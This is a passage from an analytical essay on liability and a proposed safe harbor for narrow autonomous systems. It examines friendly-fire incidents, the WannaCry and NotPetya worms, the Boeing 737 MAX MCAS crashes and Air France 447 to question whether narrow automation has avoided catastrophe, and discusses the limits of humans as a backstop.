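
In the deadliest American case, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system can automate everything from tracking to firing, but in this case people decided to fire. They had about four minutes after the plane appeared on radar.

Aegis correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacker would. Ding attributes the crew's error partly to the display, which did not show how fast an altitude was changing, so operators had to compare successive readings in their heads or on paper during a fight with Iranian speedboats. By another account, Aegis had given the airliner a new track number and assigned the old one to a Navy plane that was landing. Crew members who asked about the old number would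 have received accurate data about the Navy plane instead of the airliner.

The 290 deaths far exceed SB 53's threshold of 50, but the case doesn't count against premise 2 because Aegis wasn't acting autonomously. A supporter of automation could cite it as a case where people got the altitude wrong although the software had it right. Victims' relatives sued the US government and the makers of the weapon system, but in *Koohi v. United States* (1992) a federal appeals court held that the law bars such claims when they arise from combat. Military systems have therefore built much of their record outside the liability rules that a safe harbor would modify.

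In October 2007, a computer-assisted anti-aircraft gun malfunctioned during an army exercise at Lohatlha, South Africa, and killed nine soldiers. Early news reports suspected the software, but officials later blamed a broken mechanical pin, which makes the accident weaker evidence about narrow AI than its reputation suggests. Still, the gun killed soldiers nearby even though its purpose was limited to shooting at aircraft.

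More recent cases resemble those of 2003. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the cruiser's crew mistook the jets for anti-ship missiles launched by the Houthis, the Yemeni group that had attacked the ships that night. The crew of the first jet ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet.

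The Gettysburg also had Aegis, but unlike the Vincennes it was working with bad data. Its IFF and the data link that shares aircraft positions had been failing for weeks, and the crew on duty did not know the IFF was down. Investigators still held the captain responsible because he had enough other information to make the right decision. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with its strike group, and U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists the lack of joint training among the causes.

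People were also slow to stop the shooting. The Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", but the officer in charge of the watch gave no cease-fire order for almost five minutes. The two launches came within about a minute of each other, so preventing the second would have required someone to act much faster.

In March 2026, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait, apparently shot down by Kuwaiti air defenses. All six crew members survived (Abraham 2026, *Iran war*). The role of automation is unclear, so the incident adds to the count of friendly-fire losses but provides little evidence about autonomous systems.

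### What kept the losses small in 2003

Missile supply was not much of a limit. A Patriot launcher holds at least four missiles, and the coalition had about 60 batteries with several launchers each. The battery with 15 false tracks could probably have fired at most of them. A shortage of targets doesn't explain the outcome either, since many friendly aircraft were flying.

The death toll stayed below SB 53's threshold largely because the aircraft were fighters, which carry one or two people each. Even 15 mistaken shootdowns would have killed at most about 30 people. Shooting down a single airliner would have exceeded the threshold, and Patriot's software did nothing to keep airliners out of range.

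Orders had mixed effects, and the one to put the launchers on standby failed within two weeks. After White's death, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's engagements, withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defense, and no Patriot fired again during the invasion. The ban could have led to losses, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to request permission. Hawley considers it lucky that Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles at areas the Patriots were defending.

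The Army later adopted a more precise rule. According to Brookings, the Army's manual lets crews engage aircraft only in manual mode, while they typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. This rule probably would not have saved either plane in 2003. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, so crews could still have engaged both in automatic mode.

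The same problem weakens the argument that a narrow task makes a system safer. The Defense Science Board notes that Patriot had no role against aircraft in 2003, only against ballistic missiles and, in self-defense, anti-radiation missiles. It still shot down two aircraft because its software misidentified them. A chess program cannot act on anything outside the game, but a system that acts on physical objects stays within its assigned task only as long as it identifies those objects correctly.

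The crews' distrust is the clearest reason more aircraft were not lost. Officers at two batteries declined to fire when the display indicated they should, and in one case when they were also ordered to. They acted as a human backstop, but the Army's training had discouraged such skepticism. Officers at the battery that shot White down became skeptical only after his death.

### The comparison with manual fire

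People also shoot down friendly aircraft with little help from software. In 1994, American fighter pilots destroyed two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq. On 4 December 2026, an American aircraft shot down a US F-16 in what the military calls "incorrect targeting", according to *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft* (Phillips, 2026). CNA (2018), a research organization that works for the US military, reports that friendly fire of all kinds caused 17% of American casualties in the major combat phase of the 2003 war. CNA also concludes that requiring a person to approve each shot would not eliminate the risk to civilians. Its *AI and Autonomy in War* argues that common fears about military autonomy involve little risk of civilian casualties or friendly fire.

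The reply is right that automatic fire should be compared with what people would have done in the same traffic and with the same time to decide, not with perfection. But CNA's 17% is a share of casualties, while Patriot's 18% is a share of engagements, so the first cannot serve as a baseline for the second. There may also be no workable manual defense against ballistic missiles, in which case the choice is between automatic fire and no defense.

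A purely human baseline is also hard to find. Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever the crew's formal authority, partly because people who only supervise a system become worse at taking over. The crew that shot down the Tornado approved the shot, but the software had identified the target for them.

Scharre adds that identical machines can all make the same mistake at once, whereas different people tend to make different ones. Average error rates do not capture this risk. A fleet of autonomous weapons might therefore have fewer accidents than human crews in most years but a greater risk of a very large one. The 15 false tracks of April 2003 suggest how such an accident could begin. If that battery had been in automatic mode with its launchers ready, the software might have fired at all 15 tracks before anyone had time to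 doubt it.

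## Self-spreading malware: WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017

Whoever releases a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, usually cannot stop it afterward. Knight Capital's staff, by contrast, could have disconnected their router, and a Patriot crew can put its launchers on standby. In 2017, two worms spread around the world within hours. WannaCry, in May, locked the files on more than 200,000 computers and displayed a demand for payment. NotPetya, in June, destroyed data at companies in dozens of countries.

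Both worms were narrow and autonomous, since each did one kind of task and no person approved or directed its actions after the release. Neither used AI. Their code was fixed in advance, so they could not learn from failures or change their methods, and ControlAI's draft bill would not class them as AI systems. They are therefore not evidence of the mistakes that machine learning produces. They are better evidence about premise 3, the claim that narrowness limits harm, because that claim applies to any program with a single function. Anyone who counts decades of self-spreading code as part of the safe record also has to count these two worms.

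### WannaCry and the National Health Service

WannaCry began spreading on 12 May. The worm did not specifically target England's National Health Service (NHS), but it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. These figures come from *Investigation* (2017), by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. WannaCry locked staff out of devices at 34 of the trusts. Most of the other 46 had shut down their own systems as a precaution or lost access to data they shared with an infected trust. The worm also infected 595 family doctors' practices.

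The NHS canceled an estimated 19,494 appointments, including operations. At least 139 patients with suspected cancer had an urgent referral canceled, and five hospitals had to divert ambulances. Staff elsewhere kept working with pen and paper. Trusts reported no harm to patients, but NHS England relied on their usual reporting channels and did not count the patients sent to other hospitals, so it could have missed some harm.

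Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw in March, and the NHS's IT agency had twice urged trusts to install it. Every infected NHS organization was running an unpatched or unsupported version of Windows. The agency had inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. The United States suffered less. At a White House briefing that December, Tom Bossert, the president's homeland security adviser, blamed North Korea for the attack and said that the quality of defenses, rather than the attacker's intent, had determined who was hit.

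That Friday evening Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered a web domain whose name appeared in WannaCry's code. Each new copy of the worm tried to contact that domain and did not lock the computer if it got an answer. Hutchins discovered this "kill-switch" inadvertently (IELR Blog, 2017).

The pattern of infections suggests that the kill-switch made a large difference. Of the 34 infected trusts, 29 were in two regions that the worm reached early in the day. NHS England attributes this partly to timing rather than weaker security. Another 21 trusts had systems that contacted the kill-switch domain without being locked. Some of those contacts may have come from security staff investigating the attack, but others probably came from computers infected after Hutchins registered the domain.

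It also helped that the attack happened on a Friday. Most family doctors close for the weekend, and 44% of practices had installed the patch by Sunday evening. A parliamentary committee concluded that the NHS had been "lucky" in both respects, according to Public Finance's *NHS ‘lucky’ WannaCry attack happened on a Friday in summer* (2018). Bossert credited Hutchins but warned, "Next time, we're not going to get so lucky."

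### NotPetya's reach and cost

NotPetya came six weeks later, on 27 June. GAO's *Cyber Insurance* (2022), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes how Russian military intelligence broke into a Ukrainian company that made tax accounting software and used the software to deliver the worm, which then spread automatically. The White House called the attack part of Russia's effort to destabilize Ukraine. VentureBeat's *White House blames Russia for NotPetya cyberattack* reported that Russia denied responsibility.

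Many foreign companies used the same tax software because they did business in Ukraine. NotPetya crippled the shipping company Maersk and a European subsidiary of FedEx. The drug maker Merck had to stop production and borrow vaccine from the US emergency stockpile, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malware Attacks Impact Operations and Bottom Line*. A Pennsylvania hospital group went about a week without the computer systems it used for surgery, radiology and heart patients, according to the US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020).

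The usual estimate of NotPetya's total damage is $10 billion. GAO attributes it to the Justice and Homeland Security departments, and *War, Terrorism, and Catastrophe in Cyber Insurance* (Bateman 2020) attributes it to an insurance-industry service, but these sources may not be independent. The estimate also fits poorly with another claim. *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (Axios 2018) cites the security firm ESET as saying that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine, which would leave $2 billion for the rest of the world. Merck claimed at least $1.3 billion, Maersk and FedEx each reported about $300 million, and the food company Mondelez lost at least $100 million. Those four losses alone add up to about $2 billion, although NotPetya hit hundreds of organizations. ESET's percentage may describe the share of infected computers better than the share of financial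 losses.

Premise 2 is false if the threshold is SB 53's $1 billion, because NotPetya's losses exceeded that amount even without the official estimate. The Justice Department put the losses of three victims, none of them Maersk, at nearly $1 billion, and adding Maersk's loss brings the total above $1 billion. Much of this was lost business rather than property damage, but the threshold serves here only as a measure of scale.

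Johansmeyer, who used to run a service that estimates insurers' losses from catastrophes, argues in *Surprising stats* that people exaggerate the danger of such attacks. He collected public estimates for 21 cyber events since 1998 that each cost at least $800 million in 2023 dollars. The average was $14.8 billion, and no event since 2007 has exceeded it. NotPetya cost $11.9 billion and WannaCry $4.8 billion, together about a fifth as much as Hurricane Ida in 2021. Insurers had modeled a malware outbreak that would cost up to $193 billion, but Johansmeyer regards projections of losses far above the historical ones as alarmist.

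Johansmeyer's data could support the view that worms are a manageable risk, but they do not support premise 2. Nineteen of his 21 events cost more than $1 billion. Not all of the events were autonomous worms, and he admits that many of the estimates come from news sites and company blogs that give no method. Still, most of the estimates would have to be badly inflated for NotPetya to be the only exception.

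### Seven minutes at Maersk

Maersk carries about a fifth of the world's shipped goods. NotPetya entered its network through the company's office in Odessa, Ukraine. Computer Weekly quotes Adam Banks, who led the company's response, as saying that the worm infected 55,000 user computers and 7,000 servers within seven minutes and then "basically ran out of things to infect". Banks ordered the whole network shut down, which took six to eight hours.

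The estimate of trading losses as a rate multiplied by time understates how much speed matters here. Knight's router lost money at a roughly steady rate, but each computer infected by a worm can infect others. If the number of infected computers doubles every *d* seconds, then a worm that starts on one computer has reached, after *t* seconds:

infected computers ≈ 2^(*t*/*d*)

Growing from one computer to 62,000 in seven minutes takes about 16 doublings, or one every 26 seconds. At that pace, stopping the worm after six minutes would have left about 13,000 computers infected, and stopping it after five would have left fewer than 3,000. Growth must have slowed as the worm ran short of targets, so stopping it a minute earlier would have saved somewhat fewer computers than this. But no human backstop works that fast, and at Maersk most of the damage was done before anyone could act.

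The worst loss was Active Directory, the Windows service that stores user accounts and permissions. Maersk could not rebuild its network without it. The company kept copies on connected servers around the world, and at first its staff believed that NotPetya had destroyed every one. Then they learned that a power cut had taken the server in Lagos, Nigeria, offline before the worm could reach it. Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025) reports Banks's account that a local administrator removed the hard drive and the company jet collected both him and the drive.

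Restoring the directory still took nine days, according to Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms*. About 10,000 outside staff helped, and Maersk could use its backups of other data because the worm had not infected its mainframes, Linux machines or storage network. It reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. Its chairman, quoted by Ti Insight, said shipping volume fell only 20% in the meantime because employees handled the rest manually. Full recovery took three months. Banks puts the cost at $700 million before lost revenue, more than twice what Maersk reported in 2017.

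He also estimates that the Lagos server saved up to four weeks. A 20% drop over ten days equals the loss of two days' shipping. Four more weeks at the same level would have added more than five days to that loss, even if employees could have kept up the manual work for that long.

### Chance as a form of containment

The power cut protected Maersk's directory by chance. Such luck is easy to overlook in a record of past harm, because a lucky company and a well-prepared one may report the same loss. Only the well-prepared company has much reason to expect a similar result next time.

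Maersk's escape may have been less of a fluke than it sounds. A worldwide company has servers in many places with unreliable power, and each extra copy of its directory raises the chance that at least one is offline when a worm strikes. If each copy is independently offline 1% of the time, that chance is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%, with ten copies and about 63% with 100. A single backup always kept offline would have been much safer than either arrangement. Andrew Powell, who became Maersk's security chief after the attack, calls offline backups the best thing a company can invest in.

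Hutchins succeeded through both preparation and luck. He was a skilled researcher who was already examining the worm, and someone else might have registered the domain later if he had not. But the kill switch existed only because WannaCry's developers had put the check in the code. NotPetya had no comparable switch that would have halted it worldwide.

Patching was the most deliberate form of containment. It protected many computers from WannaCry but was less effective against NotPetya, which could also infect up-to-date machines. The worms' narrow function did little to limit their reach. Hospitals, ports and vaccine plants do very different work, but they all depend on Windows computers, so a program with one function could disrupt all of them.

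The worms' modest capability helped defenders. WannaCry could not remove the check that stopped it, and neither worm could look for a new way in when an old one failed. They had these limits because their code was fixed, not because they were narrow, and the AI-run intrusions of 2025 and 2026 may not share them.

### The reply that malware is meant to do harm

A defender of the safe harbor can reply that people write malware to do damage. NotPetya's developers would never have submitted a safety case, and no auditor would have approved one. Releasing the worm was a crime regardless of the rules for lawful products. Stricter liability would hardly have deterred the developers either. In 2020 the United States charged six Russian officers over NotPetya and other attacks, but all six lived in Russia.

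The reply refutes the claim that a safe harbor would have excused the people behind NotPetya. It does not defend premise 2 as worded, because that premise covers narrow autonomous systems regardless of what their developers intended. Rewording the premise to say that no lawful narrow product has caused a catastrophe would exclude all malware from the record, including the many worms that did little damage, and so make the record shorter.

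Intent also explains less of the harm than the reply implies. If the attack was meant to destabilize Ukraine, some of the damage to Merck and Maersk went beyond its purpose, and the attackers failed to contain the worm much as Knight failed to contain its router. They may not have cared, since any company that filed taxes in Ukraine was an obvious victim. Either way, the worm spread beyond Ukraine even though it had only one function.

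Lawful products also played a part, since the tax software was an ordinary commercial program. The flaw that helped NotPetya spread had become public through a leak of US National Security Agency tools, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Week in Review* (2018). A company could lawfully build a narrow AI system that finds security flaws so that customers can fix them, and someone could then steal it and use it to break in. Under Aguirre's scheme, an auditor could insist that the system's safety case cover theft.

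The safe harbor would then determine who pays when victims cannot recover their losses from the thief. After NotPetya, insurance covered only about $3 billion of the estimated $10 billion in losses, according to Bateman. Some of Merck's insurers refused to pay because their policies excluded acts of war, and the dispute lasted until a 2024 settlement. If a thief did similar damage with a stolen AI system that its developer had guarded with reasonable care, the victims would bear the uninsured losses under fault-based liability.

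## The Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019

The Boeing 737 MAX is harder for a defender of the safe harbor to dismiss than malware, which was written by people who meant to do harm. It was a lawful product that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified as safe in March 2017. Within about two years, two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly forced their noses down.

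The software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), did not learn or plan. When a few measurements crossed a threshold, it moved one part of the tail without requiring the pilots' approval. In Aguirre's terms, it was autonomous but neither general nor intelligent.

### What MCAS was for

In 2011 Boeing wanted a more fuel-efficient plane to compete with a new Airbus model. It believed it had no time to design one from scratch, so it decided to put larger engines on the existing 737. The 737 sits so low that the new engines had to go further forward and higher, which changed how the plane flew. The most detailed account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

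A plane's angle of attack is the angle between its wing and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too steep, the wing loses lift and the plane stalls. When the angle was already high, the MAX's new engines tended to push the nose up further. In one test maneuver at a high angle, the control column also went slack as the pilot pulled back, although the rules require smooth handling. To fix these problems, Boeing added MCAS, which brought the nose down at a high angle of attack by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

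In the first design, MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the plane handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing let MCAS act at those speeds too and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also activate repeatedly as long as the measured angle of attack stayed high, and each movement added to the last unless the pilots had fully reversed it.

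Every MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on each flight. These sensors are exposed to birds and ground equipment, and CNN counted at least 216 reports since 2004 of sensors that failed or needed attention. In its hazard assessment, Boeing did not rate an unwanted MCAS activation as dangerous enough to require input from a second sensor, largely because it expected pilots to deal with the problem. Boeing finished its analysis of possible failures before the 2016 redesign and did not repeat it afterwards.

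In December 2015, one engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. When the question of faulty readings came up again the following June, a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS "shuts down immediately" in that case. Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for an Air Force tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and stopped when the pilot pulled back on the stick.

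Most MAX pilots had never heard of MCAS. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to switch pilots from the older 737 without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required it. According to the minutes of a 2013 meeting, presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to more demanding certification and training. On 30 March 2016, hours after senior managers approved the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the request with the managers' approval of the redesign.

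### Three flights with the same fault

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX flew from Denpasar to Jakarta with a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor that a mechanic had just installed. The sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled against it. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit's spare seat, recognized the problem and told the crew to flip two switches that cut electric power to the stabilizer. The crew adjusted the stabilizer by hand for most of the flight and landed safely.

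The captain then wrote in the maintenance log that the speed and altitude readings had disagreed and that a warning light had come on. He did not mention that the stabilizer had moved by itself, that the crew had used the cutout switches, or that the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, had activated. The Indonesian investigators' final report lists the incomplete log among nine contributing factors, along with MCAS's reliance on one sensor, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*. Safety analysts can use a near miss like this one to estimate the risk of an accident only if somebody reports it.

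The next day a new crew took off from Jakarta in the same plane without knowing what had saved it on its previous flight. MCAS activated more than 20 times. Thirteen minutes after takeoff, the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The captain had flown 737s for more than 5,100 hours and the first officer for more than 4,200.

The second crash came on 10 March 2019. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX with no known technical problems took off from Addis Ababa, and its left sensor soon began to give false readings. MCAS activated four times, and the plane hit the ground six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board.

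Investigators disagreed about the role of the Ethiopian crew. According to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, the Ethiopian final report gives the probable cause as MCAS's repeated commands, triggered by false sensor data. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* says the investigation found that the crew could not have recovered without a suitable procedure or training. US investigators thought the Ethiopian investigators had paid too little attention to human performance, according to NTSB (2023), a statement by the National Transportation Safety Board. But the Board had found in 2019 that pilots on all three flights did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

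### Four seconds to respond

Boeing had assumed that an unwanted activation would look to pilots like a runaway stabilizer, a fault they already trained for, and that they would respond within four seconds. The four-second figure came from FAA guidance. An international panel of regulators later looked for studies supporting the guidance and found none.

Boeing had evidence against the assumption. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, the airlines or their pilots about it.

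The real fault was also more confusing than the one Boeing had simulated. A bad angle-of-attack reading set off the stick shaker and false speed and altitude warnings as well, so the crew had to identify the stabilizer problem among several apparent ones. Boeing never tested how pilots would cope with all of these at once. An alert meant to show when the two sensors disagreed did not work on more than 80% of MAX planes. Boeing had discovered this in August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020.

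The Indonesian report, as quoted in AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, concludes that the assumptions about how crews would respond were incorrect. Those assumptions had allowed Boeing to use a single sensor. In November 2018, a Boeing official told the union of American Airlines pilots that "the function and trained pilot are part of the system". A union official answered that the Lion Air pilots "didn't even know the damn system was on the airplane".

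In the earlier cases, Knight's staff and the Patriot officers who held their fire stepped in when something looked wrong. Boeing, by contrast, had planned to rely on pilots as the backstop in place of a second sensor, and had given them a few seconds to diagnose a function it had not told them about. The one crew that recovered had help from a third pilot, whose presence Boeing's safety assessment did not assume.

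### The estimate of December 2018

On 7 November 2018 the FAA issued an emergency directive that reminded pilots how to handle a runaway stabilizer. A draft had mentioned MCAS, but the FAA deleted the reference. Three days later Boeing described MCAS in a message to airlines, many of which had been asking for information.

In early December, FAA staff estimated that if the directive stayed in force but Boeing never fixed the software, the MAX would have more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the life of the fleet. They expected the fleet to reach 4,800 planes and last 30 years. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, which it expected by July 2019.

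This decision was less reckless than the estimated total of 15 crashes suggests, because most of those crashes were predicted for later years, when the fleet would be much larger. If all 4,800 planes flew for 30 years, they would accumulate 144,000 system-years (one system-year is one plane in operation for one year), so 15 crashes would mean one per 9,600 system-years. There were 387 MAX planes by the time of the second crash. Even if all of them had been flying for the four months since the directive, they would have accumulated only about 129 system-years. At the estimated rate, the chance of a crash in that time would have been about 1 in 75.

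But the estimate depended heavily on another assumption about pilots, that only 1 in 100 would fail to respond properly. In simplified form:

expected crashes ≈ number of faults × share of crews that fail to recover

If 1% of crews failed to recover from the fault, fifteen crashes would imply about 1,500 faults over the life of the fleet. If 10% failed, the same number of faults would cause 150 crashes. By December 2018, one crew had crashed and another, flying from Denpasar, had recovered with outside help. By March 2019, two of the three crews known to have faced the fault had crashed. Three cases are too few to give a reliable rate, and other crews may have recovered without reporting the fault, since even the Denpasar crew reported little of what happened. But if the true rate were 1%, the chance of two or more failures in three attempts would be about 1 in 3,400.

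It is unclear who at the top of the FAA knew about the estimate. Ali Bahrami, its head of aviation safety, later said he was not familiar with the details. In February 2019 he and other FAA officials briefed two leading members of the committee and described the Lion Air crash as a "one-off". Boeing delivered nearly 150 more 737 MAXs between the two crashes.

After the second crash, regulators in China, Britain, Australia and several other countries grounded the MAX within two days. On the evening of 12 March, the FAA said it had no basis for grounding the plane. It reversed that decision the next afternoon, after Boeing showed it how similar the two flights were. According to Flightradar24, the worldwide grounding lasted 20 months. Boeing redesigned MCAS to use both sensors and not to activate repeatedly, and it recommended simulator training for pilots, which it had previously worked hard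 to avoid.

Grounding the plane ended the harm because safety no longer depended on how quickly a crew could respond, but it came 19 weeks after the first crash. Regulators could ground the plane because they had legal power over every airline that flew it, whereas nobody had comparable power over the computers that spread NotPetya.

### Does MCAS count against the record?

Each crash killed far more people than SB 53's threshold requires, so premise 2 holds at that threshold only if MCAS does not count as a narrow autonomous system.

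One reply is that the crashes resulted from an ordinary engineering failure, which aviation law already governs. MCAS followed fixed rules, would not be an AI system under ControlAI's draft, and has little in common with the systems people want to restrict. Aguirre's safe harbor would also leave existing safety regulation in place, so it would not have made the MAX easier to certify.

The reply is right about that, but the existing law did not prevent the crashes. In February 2019, between the two crashes, an FAA office drafted a review that found no rule violations in how Boeing had certified MCAS. The certification process also resembled the safety-case approval in Aguirre's scheme. The FAA at first kept the approval of key safety analyses covering MCAS for itself, but in the last months before certification it delegated that approval to Boeing employees authorized to act on its behalf.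 A safe harbor that depends on a safety case would need rules about who may approve the case and when a redesign requires a new one. It would also need evidence for any claim that people will catch the system's mistakes.

Under purely fault-based liability, Boeing could also cite the FAA's finding in court as evidence of reasonable care. The families would need evidence such as the 10-second simulator test, which was in Boeing's internal files. The test became public through a congressional investigation that collected about 600,000 pages of records. Under strict liability, the families could win without such evidence.

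The opposite reply is that the record of narrow automation consists of functions like MCAS. As with the worms, a defender who counts the decades of uneventful use of fixed-rule software, including airliner autopilots, must also count its failures. Aviation's record may still be very good with the two crashes included, but premise 2 is that there have been no catastrophes, rather than few.

Narrowness limited the harm in one respect. MCAS could affect only the plane it was installed on, so a single failure could kill little more than one planeload of people. All 387 planes had the same flaw, but a faulty sensor had to trigger it, and sensors usually fail one at a time. A flaw triggered by something that reaches every plane at once, such as a bad software update, could have crashed many planes, even in an equally narrow function.

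## Air France 447 and the loss of the human ability to take over

The MAX pilots had to counteract software that kept acting on a false reading. When the speed readings failed on an Air France Airbus A330 on 1 June 2009, the autopilot switched itself off and the pilots had to fly the plane themselves. They lost control within about a minute, and all 228 people on board died.

The crash is a weak counterexample to premise 2 because the autopilot did nothing dangerous. It is more relevant to premise 3, because people limited the harm in several of the earlier cases, and long use of automation can make people worse at doing so.

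### From autopilot to stall

Flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic at night from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, at about 35,000 feet. The captain had just gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, uses the flight recorders to reconstruct what happened next.

The plane measured its speed with Pitot probes, small tubes that face the oncoming air. Ice crystals probably blocked them, and the speed readings no longer matched. At 2:10:05 a.m. UTC the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. The flight computers also switched to a backup mode that no longer prevented the pilots from stalling the plane.

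The copilot in the right seat took over. The plane was rolling to the right, and he moved his sidestick from side to side, almost to its limits, while also pulling it back, which raised the nose. According to BEA's simulation, if he had done nothing, the plane would have rolled gradually but barely changed its pitch or altitude. Instead it climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed. The other copilot noticed the climb and asked him several times to descend, and he lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb.

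The stall warning came on at 2:10:51 and sounded for 54 seconds. A pilot recovers from a stall by lowering the nose. The copilot applied full thrust and kept raising the nose, and neither man mentioned the warning. When the captain came back, about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected, the plane was falling at around 10,000 feet a minute with its nose up. It hit the sea at 2:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection.

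The design of the stall warning made things worse. Below a measured speed of 60 knots, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and silenced the warning. The warning therefore stopped when the stall was deepest and restarted when the copilot lowered the nose, which was the correct way to recover. At least twice, he responded by raising the nose again.

The original fault was brief. The left speed display was wrong for 29 seconds, and the right one for at most 61 seconds.

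### What the pilots had practiced

The captain had nearly 11,000 flying hours, and the copilots had about 6,500 and 2,900. But neither copilot had ever trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to deal with unreliable speed readings there. They had practiced stalls in a simulator, but at a much lower altitude and expecting the warning. They had also done a simulator exercise on unreliable speed readings a few months before the crash, but it didn't include the stream of failure messages that appeared on the real flight.

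Flying hours are a poor measure of this kind of practice. In the six months before the crash, the copilot at the controls had logged 368 hours but only 18 takeoffs and 16 landings. Long-haul pilots spend most of their time in cruise with the autopilot on, so he had spent most of those hours supervising it. An internal Air France review had found that long-haul pilots and pilots who had learned to fly through airline training sometimes had poor handling skills.

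BEA studied 13 other flights on which an A330 or the similar A340 lost reliable speed readings in cruise, as Air France 447 did. All 13 stayed within safe limits, and apart from deliberate descents their altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet. But BEA found no sign that any of the crews had followed the official procedure for this fault, and four had not recognized it. Airbus, Air France and the regulators had considered the risk under control because a procedure existed and no flight had strayed far from its path, but the procedure was not the reason those flights had ended safely.

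French courts took 17 years to decide whether Airbus and Air France were to blame. In 2023 a lower court acquitted both companies of involuntary manslaughter. It found that they had been imprudent in some respects but saw no certain causal link to the crash (Claims Journal, *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash*, 2026). In May 2026 an appeals court held them "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each €225,000, the maximum (Arab News, *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*). Airbus said it would appeal (Al Jazeera, *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty of manslaughter in 2009 crash*, 2026).

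The acquittal points to a problem for victims under any liability rule. When a person was supposed to catch the failure, the developer can argue that this person caused the accident. Even under strict liability, the families would have to show that the product helped cause the crash.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, described the underlying problem 26 years before the crash. *Ironies of Automation* argues that automating a process can make the remaining human job harder. The paper is mainly about chemical plants and similar industries, but it includes some examples from cockpits.

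She argues that designers tend to see the operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. This leaves the operator with the tasks that nobody knew how to automate, above all taking over when something unusual goes wrong.

Those tasks require skills that the automation no longer lets the operator practice. Manual control gets clumsier with disuse, and knowledge of the process becomes harder to recall. People only acquire that knowledge properly by using it and seeing the results. Yet a process that needs a manual takeover is probably already behaving abnormally, so the operator has to be more skilled than usual. Bainbridge noted that the people who ran the first automated plants had once controlled them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

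The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge mentions manual operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to take over from a computer immediately has no time to do this.

In the meantime, the operator is supposed to watch. Experiments going back to the 1940s had found that even highly motivated people can keep their attention for only about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails.

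Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the most spending on training. A company that buys automation to save labor is unlikely to welcome that expense. Thirty years later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed case studies from three fields and found that the technology had become faster and more reliable, but the ironies Bainbridge described remained.

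### Trusting the wrong instrument

People can keep their skills and still fail to step in when an automated system goes wrong, if they never doubt it. Bainbridge expected people to monitor automation poorly once it had worked acceptably for a long time, a problem usually called over-trust or complacency.

BEA suspects that over-trust played a part on Flight 447. The A330 has a flight director, a pair of crossbars on the main display that show the pilot where to point the nose. The crossbars vanished when the speed readings failed, then came back several times, and at some points they pointed nose-up. BEA thinks the copilot, under stress and overloaded, probably relied on them without checking them against anything else. He may also have believed that an Airbus can't stall, which is roughly true in its normal mode.

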